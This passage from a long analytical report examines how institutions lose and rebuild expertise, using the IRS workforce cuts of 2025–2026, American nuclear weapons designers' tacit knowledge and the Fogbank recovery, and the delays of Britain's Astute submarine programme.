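The IRS was also slow to improve its training. A 2019 law required it to produce a training strategy, and it decided to set up a central "IRS University". TIGTA (2025) found that, as of April 2025, the university had not yet begun technical training for revenue agents.

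### The cuts of 2025 and the attempted recall

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze hiring across the government and began offering federal employees paid leave until September if they agreed to resign. According to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (June 2026), the IRS lost 31,273 employees between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30 per cent of its workforce, and hired about 2,000. The departures included 3,864 revenue agents, about 33 per cent of the agency's revenue agents.

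These figures imply that the IRS had about 11,700 revenue agents before the cuts and 7,800 after them. Even after the hiring surge, it was still below its 2010 headcount. Many of the 11,700 were probably still in training, since the two main audit divisions had employed only 7,135 agents in March 2023, less than two years earlier.

Departures were heaviest among the oldest and youngest employees. Forty per cent of those aged 55 or over left, as did 43 per cent of those under 25. The IRS therefore lost many of the employees most likely to train others, as well as many of its newest recruits.

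Federal employees have little job protection during their probationary period, so the newest staff were the easiest to dismiss. In February and March 2025 the IRS sent termination notices to 7,315 of them. Courts intervened, and in May the agency reinstated everyone who had not already resigned or accepted an incentive to leave. By January 2026, 2,835 had returned and the IRS was rehiring another 61. The other 4,419, or 60 per cent, had left permanently, 3,237 of them through the paid resignation offer and 1,182 without it.

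This differs sharply from the survey in which 94 per cent of the fired controllers wanted their jobs back. The comparison is not quite fair, because the government never offered the controllers money to stay away, whereas the IRS was paying people to leave while it reinstated its probationers. It had also shown them how insecure the job was. Most had been away for only two or three months, so their skills had hardly faded, but the IRS had lost their willingness to work there.

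More than 21,000 employees had signed up for one of the two main resignation programmes. In a second, smaller recall, the IRS invited 1,262 of them to return to posts it needed to fill, and 422 did. It also hired 2,287 people, none of them revenue agents, for its taxpayer service unit between September 2025 and January 2026. Nearly all of them answer taxpayers' phone calls, and 590 already worked elsewhere in the agency.

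The IRS also reassigned 1,173 employees against their will to answer telephones during the 2026 tax filing season. More than half were in grades 13 to 15, which are often held by senior, supervisory or highly specialised staff. Employees in grades 5 to 9 normally do the telephone work. The FAA had used its supervisors in much the same way after 1981, but they were returning to a job they knew.

To replace the revenue agents it has lost, the IRS would need to hire about 5,000 people at the 1980s yield to gain 3,864 trained agents. At 455 hours each, teaching them would take about 2.3 million hours, or about 15 per cent of one year's work by the remaining agents. That is an underestimate, because most of the recruits GAO studied still had classes ahead of them and some of today's remaining agents are trainees themselves. Even so, the agency could probably teach the new agents over two or three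 years if it could find enough recruits. That may be difficult, since in 2023 the IRS aimed for fewer than 4,000 recruits and hired only 34 in the first six months.

The IRS has shown little sign of trying to rebuild again. According to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), it has paused its earlier workforce plans while it writes a new one. In late 2025 it also sent termination notices to 274 employees of IRS University, but court orders cancelled the notices.

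### Why revenue held up while audits fell

Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, the year of the cuts. That total is a poor measure of the effect of losing auditors, because most people and companies report and pay their taxes without an audit, and receipts grow with incomes and prices.

Enforcement revenue, the money the IRS collects by pursuing taxpayers, is a closer measure. The table gives TIGTA's figures as reported in *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), an article on the tax website Taxgirl.

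| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year-end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Additional tax proposed after audits | $31.9bn | $29.0bn | $26.8bn |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1bn | $10.0bn | $6.5bn |
| Revenue from collecting known debts | $69.8bn | $82.1bn | $81.8bn |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1bn | $98.7bn | $93.8bn |

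Revenue from audits fell by 35 per cent in fiscal 2025, while total enforcement revenue fell by only 5 per cent. The total is a poor guide to audits because 87 per cent of it came from collecting debts already on the books. Much of that collection is done through automatic letters, which can bring in money without more auditors. The IRS restarted several kinds of these letters in February 2024, after suspending them during the pandemic.

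The IRS also started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in 2024, according to TIGTA. Taxgirl's counts by income group imply a fall of only about 21 per cent, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the IRS, counted more than 120,000 fewer new audits, which fits TIGTA's figure better. The small-business division stopped opening audits from March 2025 to the end of the fiscal year because its managers did not know what staff they would have, so the fall is not an exact measure of lost capacity.

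Few of the missing audits can have affected revenue yet. An audit of a wealthy individual takes two years on average, so most of the money from these audits in fiscal 2025 probably came from cases agents had opened in earlier years. The full cost of the cuts may not show until 2027 or later, when managers could easily attribute it to something else.

Audit capacity can also fall while headcount rises. New partnership audits fell by two-thirds in fiscal 2024, when the IRS was hiring fast and enforcement revenue reached a record high. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration attributed the overall decline to a reorganisation, shifting staff, training delays and, later, the workforce cuts.

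Revenue per employee can be even more misleading. In fiscal 2025 the unit that collects debts by telephone and letter brought in $14.1 billion with 2,857 employees, compared with $12.7 billion and 4,828 employees the year before. Revenue per employee appeared to rise by 88 per cent. TIGTA warned against reading this as a gain in productivity, because the restarted notices had brought in extra money and the IRS had counted its staff at the end of the year, after many of the people who did the work had left.

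Stopping recruitment may even improve audit figures for a while. If each recruit takes up more than 300 hours of experienced agents' audit time, an agency that hires nobody gets those hours back at once, and the lack of new agents does not affect its work until two or three years later.

Managers could look instead at the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, with 77 per cent of it coming from people who reported too little. But the figures appear several years late, and the agency estimates them partly from audits, so fewer good audits would also make the estimates less reliable.

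### Whether technology can make up for fewer auditors

The IRS argues that it can do more with fewer people. It says advanced analytics help it find high-risk taxpayers more accurately, according to Traders Union's *IRS issues fiscal 2025 operations data book as digital compliance push expands*. Treasury officials also told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12 per cent in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

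Automation works for part of the job. TIGTA (2024) found that notices and the automated collection system brought in about 74 per cent of enforcement revenue in fiscal 2022. The system collected $3.8 million per full-time worker, compared with $2.7 million per field revenue officer. Computers can also compare a tax return with what employers and banks reported and send a letter about any mismatch.

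These methods depend on the IRS already having a record of the debt or the income. They are much less useful for a private business or a chain of partnerships, where nobody else reports the income and an agent has to reconstruct it from the books. In fiscal 2022 the IRS completed 2 per cent fewer audits by letter than in 2019, but 25 per cent fewer field audits. Field audits still accounted for $19.1 billion of the $26.8 billion in additional tax that the IRS proposed in fiscal 2025.

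Better analytics could help the IRS choose which returns to audit, and it badly needs that help with large partnerships. *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (Vien, 2026) reports a TIGTA review of a sample of 36 audits, in which the IRS had proposed no change in 92 per cent. Poor selection could explain that result, but so could agents' lack of skill in finding what was wrong, which better selection software would not fix.

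GAO found that the IRS had required filing-season staff who accepted the resignation offer to stay until May or June, so the agency had almost its old workforce for the 2025 filing season. It answered about as many telephone calls as the year before and processed paper returns in 16 days instead of 20, but these results do not show how it would perform with a smaller staff. By December 2025 the amount of work waiting in key return-processing programmes had grown by about a third in a year, which TIGTA attributed to staff cuts and a government shutdown.

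The IRS also lost 29 per cent of its information technology staff in the same year, including many of the people who would build and maintain its new systems. In October 2025 TIGTA (2025) was still only planning to review how the agency used technology in audits and collection. A proper test would compare the tax that the new systems find with the tax that people actually owe, and the IRS needs experienced revenue agents to work out what they owe on complicated returns.

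## Nuclear weapons designers and knowledge that is not written down

The FAA and the IRS could give their recruits a written course. American nuclear weapons designers say that much of their job cannot be written down, and they have not been able to check their work with a full test explosion since 1992. If they are right, a state could lose the skill even if the documents and the published science survive.

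Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, MacKenzie and Spinardi, made the best-known argument for this view in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). MacKenzie reprinted the article with few changes in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

### The argument that weapons could be "uninvented"

The argument depends on the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files.

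Explicit knowledge that exists in many copies will survive almost anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise and teach it. Later generations cannot simply copy a lost skill, because the surviving instructions are incomplete, and re-creating it may be as hard as creating it was the first time. It is also hard to know whether the new skill is the same as the old one. Some archaeologists, for example, believe they have recovered the Stone Age technique of shaping flint, but they have no toolmaker from that time to compare themselves with.

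MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, although most experts held that they could not. They agreed that much of the relevant science was permanently public, but doubted that it was enough to build a weapon. The designers' tacit knowledge might vanish if design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations. A state could still build the weapons again, but it would have to reinvent part of the work.

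### What the designers said about judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. The designers used very large computer programs, but they regarded every program as an approximation and adjusted it to fit past test results. One interviewee said that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of what happened at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent.

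The designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a sense of which calculations to trust and which small departures from the plan would matter. One of them tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but could not. Factories also depended on this judgement. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, one of the two main US design laboratories, answered 150 to 200 queries per weapon system each month about parts with minor flaws.

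New designers learned through a kind of apprenticeship, taking their results to senior colleagues who had been through many tests. Even with a background in the relevant physics, a recruit needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. An air traffic controller in the 1980s needed about three years, and a revenue agent a little over two.

The workforce was also tiny. One interviewee counted about 50 good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another estimated about 70 in the late 1980s. On either count, a few dozen retirements could have removed most of the people who fully understood the job.

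MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and that the designers may have been defending their threatened occupation. The designers had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, and designing a simpler weapon would depend less on judgement. The two sociologists therefore looked for evidence that did not rest on the designers' word.

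### How long other countries took

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. It grew partly because of a decision to do more of the work on site, and partly because the practical engineering proved much harder than the physicists had expected.

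Later programmes had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, some of which are approximate.

| Programme | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Known help with weapons design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists took part |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
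| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None found |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Little, from Soviet advisers |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet team was trying to copy an American bomb from a description by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped to design it. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people for the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

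The British also set out to copy the American bomb. More than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. A 1944 plan allowed fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked only on weapons. The bomb Britain finally tested differed from the American one.

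These histories are good evidence that documents were not enough, but weaker evidence about the value of personal contact. Britain had far more contact with the original designers than the Soviet Union did, yet it took a year longer. This was partly because Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. Still, if contact with practitioners were the main constraint, Britain should have taken less time.

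Livermore, founded in 1952, had full access to the documents at Los Alamos but few experienced designers. Relations between the two laboratories were poor, which sometimes made it hard to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and a third in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Its first success came in March 1955. The documents may have left out knowledge that Livermore needed, but Livermore had also deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so some of its failures may have come from trying something new.

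The foreign programmes, by contrast, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this as evidence against a strong version of their own argument. A new group of designers could apparently learn the necessary skills without long contact with an earlier group, although doing so took several years and a large organisation.

### What a second attempt would have in its favour

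A state that gave up its weapons and later wanted them back would have some advantages over the wartime designers. It would know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and add that some of the missing skills could come from civil nuclear power or other military work. They also could not rule out an easier route to a crude weapon.

Knowing that something is possible may save more effort than time. The Soviet team was confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had, but it still took a year longer.

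Better computers should help too. The designers of the 1980s had some of the fastest machines in the world and still thought them insufficient, but computer models have improved a great deal since. The interviews are therefore no longer a reliable guide to how much judgement the work requires.

Old records are useful only to people who can interpret them. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the Livermore laboratory, described scientists who had to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s in light of modern physics. Their institution had some continuity, but a new team would have to do the same work with nobody to ask.

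Later research on disarmament has mostly treated the loss of weapons skills as a matter of degree. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) describes a spectrum based on how costly and difficult it would be for a state to rearm. The state would have to replace more than tacit knowledge, because a weapons programme also depends on factories, institutions and a shared belief that the weapons are worth having. Ritchie thinks that a state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed. This is compatible with the 1995 argument, which was that rebuilding would involve partial reinvention, not that it would be impossible.

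The argument is less helpful on how long rebuilding would take, because the countries in the table were all creating their first design workforces. Their dates also cover much more than learning. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a state needs, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. If a country spends five years building its plants, its designers can spend the same five years learning without delaying the program. The total time therefore does not show how much was due to missing tacit knowledge.

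Recovery time also depends on which weapons a state wants to be able to make again. The Manhattan Project took three years, less time than it took to train one designer in the 1980s, but it had thousands of staff and was building a much simpler weapon. A state that wanted only to reproduce its first weapon might recover quickly. Regaining the ability to design its most refined weapons could take much longer, and the interviews suggest it would take at least five to ten years even with experienced teachers. No case shows how long it would take without them.

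### The attempt to make Fogbank again

The United States has lost and recovered one small part of its weapons expertise, the ability to make a material called Fogbank. Fogbank is essential to the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles, and its details are classified. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, managed the problem.

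American factories made Fogbank in the 1980s. Production ended in the 1990s, and the agency dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. It had kept few records of the process. By 2000, when the agency began a programme to refurbish the W76, almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

NNSA recognised the danger and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to give staff two years to relearn the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute material in case they failed. It did not carry out any of these precautions properly:

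- The new plant opened about a year after its target date of March 2005. The contractor had underestimated the time needed to train and certify staff, and argued with NNSA about which safety rules applied.
- NNSA stopped funding work in the pilot plant after 2003 because other weapons had priority. It resumed the work in 2004 but did less than it had planned.
- It abandoned the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment warned against exactly this assumption.

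The new plant was also the first manufacturing facility built at the site in 30 years, so the organisation was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank.

In March 2007 staff found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. NNSA launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and factories, but it still completed the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost an extra $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

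The delay was longer for the Navy, which had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on submarines in April 2008. In June 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) cited a Los Angeles Times report that the Navy had still not received any. But NNSA had announced in February that the Navy had accepted the first one into the stockpile. If the newspaper was right, deliveries were at least 13 months late.

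Lost knowledge explains only part of the delay. GAO noted that the plant opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the programme's one-year delay. The original plan allowed two and a half years between the plant opening and the first refurbished warhead, and the actual interval was about the same. Relearning the process therefore seems to have taken roughly as long as NNSA had expected, and most of the delay was due to management.

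Even so, the agency would have needed much less time to perfect the process if it had still known how to make Fogbank. Recovery took about two and a half years after the plant opened, or eight years from the start of the refurbishment programme, even though the agency was recovering only one material, had kept a pilot plant and could call on working weapons laboratories.

*Curating the Stockpile*, a commentary from the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, objects that people used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, when NNSA only needed to give production higher priority. The group is right that NNSA could recover what it had lost. But Code Blue gave production high priority and still did not meet the deadline, so priority was not enough once NNSA had run short of time.

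A customer can lose expertise too. During the same period, NNSA was also refurbishing the B61 bomb and had not completed all the tests it had agreed to. The Air Force did not object until production was about to begin. According to GAO, Air Force officials said the officer responsible for checking the work lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so.

### Training designers without full tests

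The United States has observed a moratorium on explosive nuclear testing since 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, the government also stopped designing and producing new warheads and concentrated on refurbishing existing ones and assessing them without tests. Designers hired after 1992 could not take a new design through to a test, which had been the main way designers discovered their mistakes. British submarine designers also lost practice when orders stopped in the 1990s, but they could still test their next boat at sea.

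Tests had always been an imperfect check. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a program sometimes predicted the right result for reasons they didn't understand, and that several different models could fit the same data. But when a test gave a bad result, they had to re-examine their work.

After the moratorium, the laboratories turned to computer simulation and smaller experiments. Gusterson found that the scientists who had stayed were trying to train a new generation to maintain devices that they could not test. The work had become very narrow in some ways, since even a minor change of material in an ageing weapon could worry a design team. It had also become harder in some ways, because the scientists had to devise experiments to study a full explosion without setting one off.

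By 2026 the generation that had learned through testing had largely reached retirement age. If full training took ten years, only people who joined by about 1982 had completed it before the tests stopped. Someone who joined that year at 25 would be 69 in 2026, and someone who joined at the same age in 1987, and had just become useful when testing ended, would be 64. This calculation is rough, and some retired designers may still be advising their successors, but many of the people now teaching recruits have probably never taken a design of their own to a full test.

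This falls well short of the conditions for uninvention. The gap in testing has lasted 34 years, not two generations, and the laboratories have kept training people and working on weapons throughout. They have tried to replace one source of judgement, the experience of testing, with better models and other experiments.

The Fogbank record contains some evidence that explicit knowledge, in this case computer models, can replace experience from nuclear tests. In 2000 the models at Los Alamos could not show conclusively that a substitute material would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had been through nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough to give greater confidence in a substitute, and GAO reported that NNSA planned to certify one by the end of 2009. But no full explosion could confirm the result, and an error shared by the models and the people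 trained on them might go unnoticed.

The laboratories are still working out how to pass on their knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to knowledge, with articles on its weapons archive and on changes to how it teaches staff about weapons. An archive helps mainly with knowledge that can be written down. It is hard to establish whether courses can also teach judgement, because the designers best placed to assess it are retiring.

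NNSA does not seem to fully know what workforce it needs. GAO reported in 2026 that the agency relies on skilled contractors, and on specialised research facilities that are often decades old, to maintain and modernise the stockpile without explosive tests. A major review in 2022 had recommended a plan to revitalise the facilities and the workforce. According to Legis1, GAO's first recommendation was that NNSA complete a comprehensive analysis of the investments its workforce and programmes need.

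Meanwhile, the Congressional Research Service reports that the government has stepped up its efforts over the past decade to modernise the nuclear arsenal while maintaining the existing weapons. The extra work may give younger designers more practice, but much of the programme depends on new buildings. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that delays to the agency's major construction projects totalled 30 years as of June 2025, up from nine years in GAO's 2023 assessment, and that cost overruns had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. At the Fogbank plant, a one-year construction delay halved the time staff had for relearning their work before the deadline.

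## British nuclear submarine designers and builders after the gap of the 1990s

Britain laid down no new nuclear submarine between early 1993 and 2001, and many of the people who knew how to design and build them retired or found other work. The yard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, then resumed building with the Astute class of attack submarines. By 2009 the first boat was 57 months late and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over its original price.

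Those figures come from the National Audit Office, as cited in *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study by the American research institute RAND for the Ministry of Defence. The study is the fullest account of what went wrong, although it relies heavily on interviews with people who had worked on the programme.

### One yard and one customer

BAE Systems, a private company, has owned the Barrow yard since 1999, but only the state buys its nuclear submarines. No other British ships have reactors. Between 1963 and 1999, Britain followed its first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, with 26 more, and Barrow built all but three of them.

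The yard tried to keep its workforce busy between submarine classes by building two naval oilers and two amphibious ships. This kept some people employed, but the ships were fairly simple and were poor practice for building a densely packed submarine. When the Astute contract arrived, the yard also had to divide its remaining designers among three projects.

Workers can lose their formal qualifications too. RAND's earlier study, *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005), explains that anyone whose work could affect the reactor plant must show that they have carried out the specific task, so training alone is not enough. RAND considered whether Barrow could design diesel submarines for export instead, but rejected the idea because there were few buyers, Germany and other sellers already supplied them, and British designers were used to expensive boats.

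### From the Vanguard class to the Astute class

In earlier decades, the first boats of successive classes entered service eight to ten years apart. An attack submarine took about ten years to design and build and a missile submarine about 15, so designers could move straight from one class to the next. The first Astute came 16 years after the first Vanguard-class missile submarine.

The gap resulted partly from the end of the Cold War. In the 1980s the ministry had planned an ambitious attack submarine to counter Soviet boats. It then dropped that design for a cheaper upgrade of the existing Trafalgar class. RAND estimated that this change effectively delayed the start of a new design by a decade.

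| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Barrow starts building the first Vanguard-class boat |
| February 1993 | It lays the keel of the last one |
| March 1997 | The ministry orders three Astute-class boats |
| November 1999 | The Navy commissions the last Vanguard-class boat |
| January 2001 | Barrow lays the keel of the first Astute |
| August 2002 | The programme turns out to be more than three years late |
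| 2003 | American designers start to help, and the ministry renegotiates the contract |
| June 2007 | Barrow launches the first Astute |
| August 2010 | The Navy commissions it |

Both RAND studies report that the yard's workforce fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The 2005 study, which obtained much of its data from BAE Systems, gives the higher figure for 1990 and the lower one for the time of writing. The yard lost over three-quarters of its workforce, a larger share than the FAA lost in 1981. Some of this loss would have happened in any slack period, since in 1990 the yard was in the middle of building the Vanguard class.

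### What the yard and the ministry lost

Most of the people who left Barrow were craftsmen. Earlier drawings had contained little detail, and the craftsmen had used their experience to decide how to build what they showed. This was the kind of tacit knowledge that the weapons designers described. The computer-generated drawings for the Astute set out the steps of the work, so they could in principle have replaced some of that experience. At first they caused confusion and delay, because the workers had never used such detailed drawings and the designers had to adapt them to the workers' needs.

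Barrow's methods had also stayed the same while American yards improved theirs. For example, the yard used no pipe longer than two metres, the longest a worker could carry down into the boat, so it had to make many extra welds.

The yard had also not tested a nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first boat of a class for almost 17. RAND blamed lost knowledge and the lack of a structured test programme for delays and mishaps after the launch. In September 2007, for example, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal, which damaged their bearings. Staff at the Devonport dockyard, who refuelled and repaired the Navy's submarines, had relevant experience, but they worked for another company and BAE Systems did not involve them in the tests.

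The Ministry of Defence lost its ability to judge the work. For every class up to the Vanguard, it and the Navy had employed hundreds of engineers and designers, who drew up the initial design before the yard filled in the details. About 50 ministry staff had checked construction at Barrow. For the Astute, the ministry made the contractor responsible for the design, adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off" and cut its staff at the yard to four. The Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, which had trained the ministry's submarine experts, stopped recruiting.

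The ministry lost experts for a different reason than the yard did. The government had chosen to employ fewer of them, partly because it believed private firms could do the work more cheaply. It also assumed skilled officials would move to the contractor along with their responsibilities, but many had already retired or changed careers.

### Why both sides underestimated the gap

The ministry planned to make the Astute easy to design by combining the reactor of the Vanguard class with systems from other existing submarines. It expected only four of the 13 major systems to be new, but ten were new or heavily modified. The reactor needed a wider hull, and the design grew to more than 7,000 tons, compared with 5,200 for the Trafalgar class. Much of the older equipment was no longer available because suppliers had left the industry when orders stopped.

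The bid from VSEL, which owned the Barrow yard, included extra costs for suppliers that had not made submarine equipment for years. The ministry thought the bid too cautious, and someone RAND interviewed called it "an expensive and dull design". GEC Marconi, which had little or no experience of submarines, offered a lower price and won.

GEC Marconi bought the yard during the competition, in June 1995, but kept the two bidding teams apart until it had signed the contract. When the yard's staff were then able to read the winning bid, they realised that the team behind it had not understood how hard the job would be. The competition had prevented the people with the most experience from correcting the estimate.

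Negotiations made the estimate even more optimistic. GEC Marconi had proposed a reserve of £451 million for unexpected problems, but the final contract included £133 million, or about 5 per cent of the price. RAND considered a reserve of at least 10 to 15 per cent normal for a complex project.

The contractor then put its design team in Farnborough, in the south of England, and did not integrate the Barrow designers who had worked on the Vanguard class. It had no complete plan for design and construction and no effective way to measure progress. The ministry had too few people on site to notice these problems, so more than five years passed after the contract was signed before anyone discovered that the programme was years late.

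### Separating lost skills from other causes

In 2005 RAND warned that it would be difficult to separate the effect of the gap from everything else that had gone wrong. Its later study calls the gap a big contributor but also describes several other causes:

- Software: the ministry expected three-dimensional design software to save labour, but it raised costs. The yard had used such software only for surface ships, and few British designers knew how to use it for anything as complex as a submarine.
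- Contract terms: the ministry paid the contractor for milestones such as the volume of pipe installed. The yard therefore fitted pipes and cables before the design was complete, and later had to rip some of them out. The contract also contained about 13,000 technical requirements, some of which conflicted.
- Ownership: the yard changed hands repeatedly in the 1990s, and many experienced project managers left.
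- Prices: inflation was higher than the contract assumed, and the yard won less surface ship work than expected, so the submarines had to bear more of its overheads.

In 2007 the ministry added £580 million to the contract because of inflation and because assumptions about the yard's schedule had not been met. That was 43 per cent of the £1.35 billion overrun reported in 2009. Lost skills may explain some of the £580 million, since a late boat is exposed to more years of inflation, but they do not explain the whole overrun.

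Several of these causes made one another worse. Software that is hard to adapt does more damage in a yard with few experienced designers, and a ministry with more experts might have noticed sooner that the yard was installing pipes too early. No one can reliably say how much of the delay each cause produced.

The United States offers a rough comparison. In the early 1990s its navy considered closing Electric Boat, one of the country's two nuclear submarine yards, and reopening it when it needed new boats. RAND estimated that this would cost about £1 billion, mostly for rebuilding and retraining the workforce, and recommended ordering another submarine to fill the gap, which the government did. By 2003 Electric Boat had enough experienced designers to lend some to Britain. But it also had a richer customer, so one extra order might not have prevented Barrow's problems.

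### Borrowing designers from Electric Boat

In 2003 the ministry arranged through the US government for about 100 of Electric Boat's designers and managers to work on the Astute. About a dozen moved to Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, began to produce the detailed drawings and taught the yard's workers to fit out sections of the submarine upright before joining them. They also helped write the missing master plan, and one of them eventually became BAE Systems' project director for the Astute.

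This group was small compared with the yard's 3,000 employees, but it could still make a large difference because a shortage of finished drawings was holding up much of the other work. RAND attributes the progress that followed to Electric Boat, to the contractor's own growing expertise and to the ministry's closer involvement.

The ministry renegotiated the contract in the same year. It removed the price ceiling and added about £430 million, while BAE Systems agreed to cover about £250 million of the overrun. The design team moved to Barrow. The ministry increased its staff there to more than 30 and took back responsibility for the design from the fourth boat onward.

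The Barrow shipyard launched the first Astute four years after the Americans arrived, and the Royal Navy commissioned it three years later. That was more than 13 years after the contract, compared with the ten years RAND gives as usual. The real difference was larger, because RAND counts from an earlier stage of design.

Judged by its hardest work, the yard had recovered by about 2010, when it again delivered the first boat of a new class. It had foreign help, and some of the people RAND interviewed thought the yard was not applying all the lessons of the first boat to the next ones.

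### The price of keeping a core of designers

In 2005 the yard was about to face another gap. Design work on the Astute was running down, and the government had not decided whether to replace the Vanguard class. If it chose not to, the next new design might be almost 20 years away. RAND advised the ministry to keep about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen working on submarines between programmes, at a cost of roughly £15 million a year.

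The core of 200 would include staff from major suppliers. Some specialities would need only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering would need about two dozen each. When a new programme began, the team could grow to about 750 by recruiting from other ship projects and outside the industry. RAND based the size of the core on interviews and records of earlier programmes, and nobody had tested whether it would be enough.

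RAND was most concerned about the few people who could lead a whole design, because they took 10 to 15 years to develop, at least as long as it takes to train a nuclear weapons designer. It was much vaguer about rebuilding the design workforce after another gap, which it estimated would take "several years and significant funding".

The harder problem was finding useful work for the core designers. They could improve later boats of the Astute class, study ideas for future submarines, develop unmanned underwater vehicles or join American projects. None of these was a full substitute for designing a new submarine. Concept studies occupy only 25 to 50 people, and designers who never see their designs built do not learn from the mistakes that construction reveals. American nuclear weapons designers had the same problem after testing ended.

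Even so, keeping a core of designers looks cheap. At £15 million a year, it would have cost £240 million over the 16 years between the first Vanguard and the first Astute. Ignoring changes in prices, it would have paid for itself if it had prevented about 18 per cent of the overrun reported in 2009. But it would have preserved only design skills. The yard would still have lost welders and test engineers, and the ministry would still have cut its own experts.

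RAND recommended starting a new submarine every 18 months, or every 24 at most, to keep the builders in practice. It estimated that steady work could also cut the cost of each boat by 5 to 10 per cent. Three years later, in *Sustaining Key Skills in the UK Naval Industry*, Pung, Smallman and colleagues (2008) still thought the ministry would probably have to change or add to its shipbuilding plans to keep its designers and engineers.

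### The yard in 2026

Britain decided to replace its Vanguard-class missile submarines, and Barrow is now building four of the new Dreadnought class. It is also working on SSN-AUKUS, an attack submarine for the British and Australian navies under a defence pact with the United States. *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule* (Langford, 2026) reports that the preliminary design review for SSN-AUKUS ended on 1 July 2026, about three months early.

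That is a good sign for design skills. In 2005 RAND thought that Britain had too few submarine designers to run two new programmes at once, and Britain now has one class under construction and another in design. But a preliminary review takes place before most of the detailed drawings are made, and the Astute programme ran into trouble with its detailed drawings.

Production has recovered much less. *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*, Scott's article for the defence publisher Janes, reports that only five of the seven Astutes had left Barrow by February 2026, almost 29 years after the first contract. The sixth, Agamemnon, took more than 13 years to build. It first reached its base on the Clyde in October, according to *UK MoD signs GBP 8.7 billion nuclear submarine maintenance contract* (Cazalet, 2026). The last boat was still in the assembly hall in February 2026, and its delivery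 date was uncertain after a fire there in October 2024.

The government now wants a new submarine every 18 months. That would be close to the old pace of the Barrow yard, which completed 23 nuclear submarines between 1963 and 1999, or about one every 19 months. The first six Astutes left for their base about 40 months apart on average.

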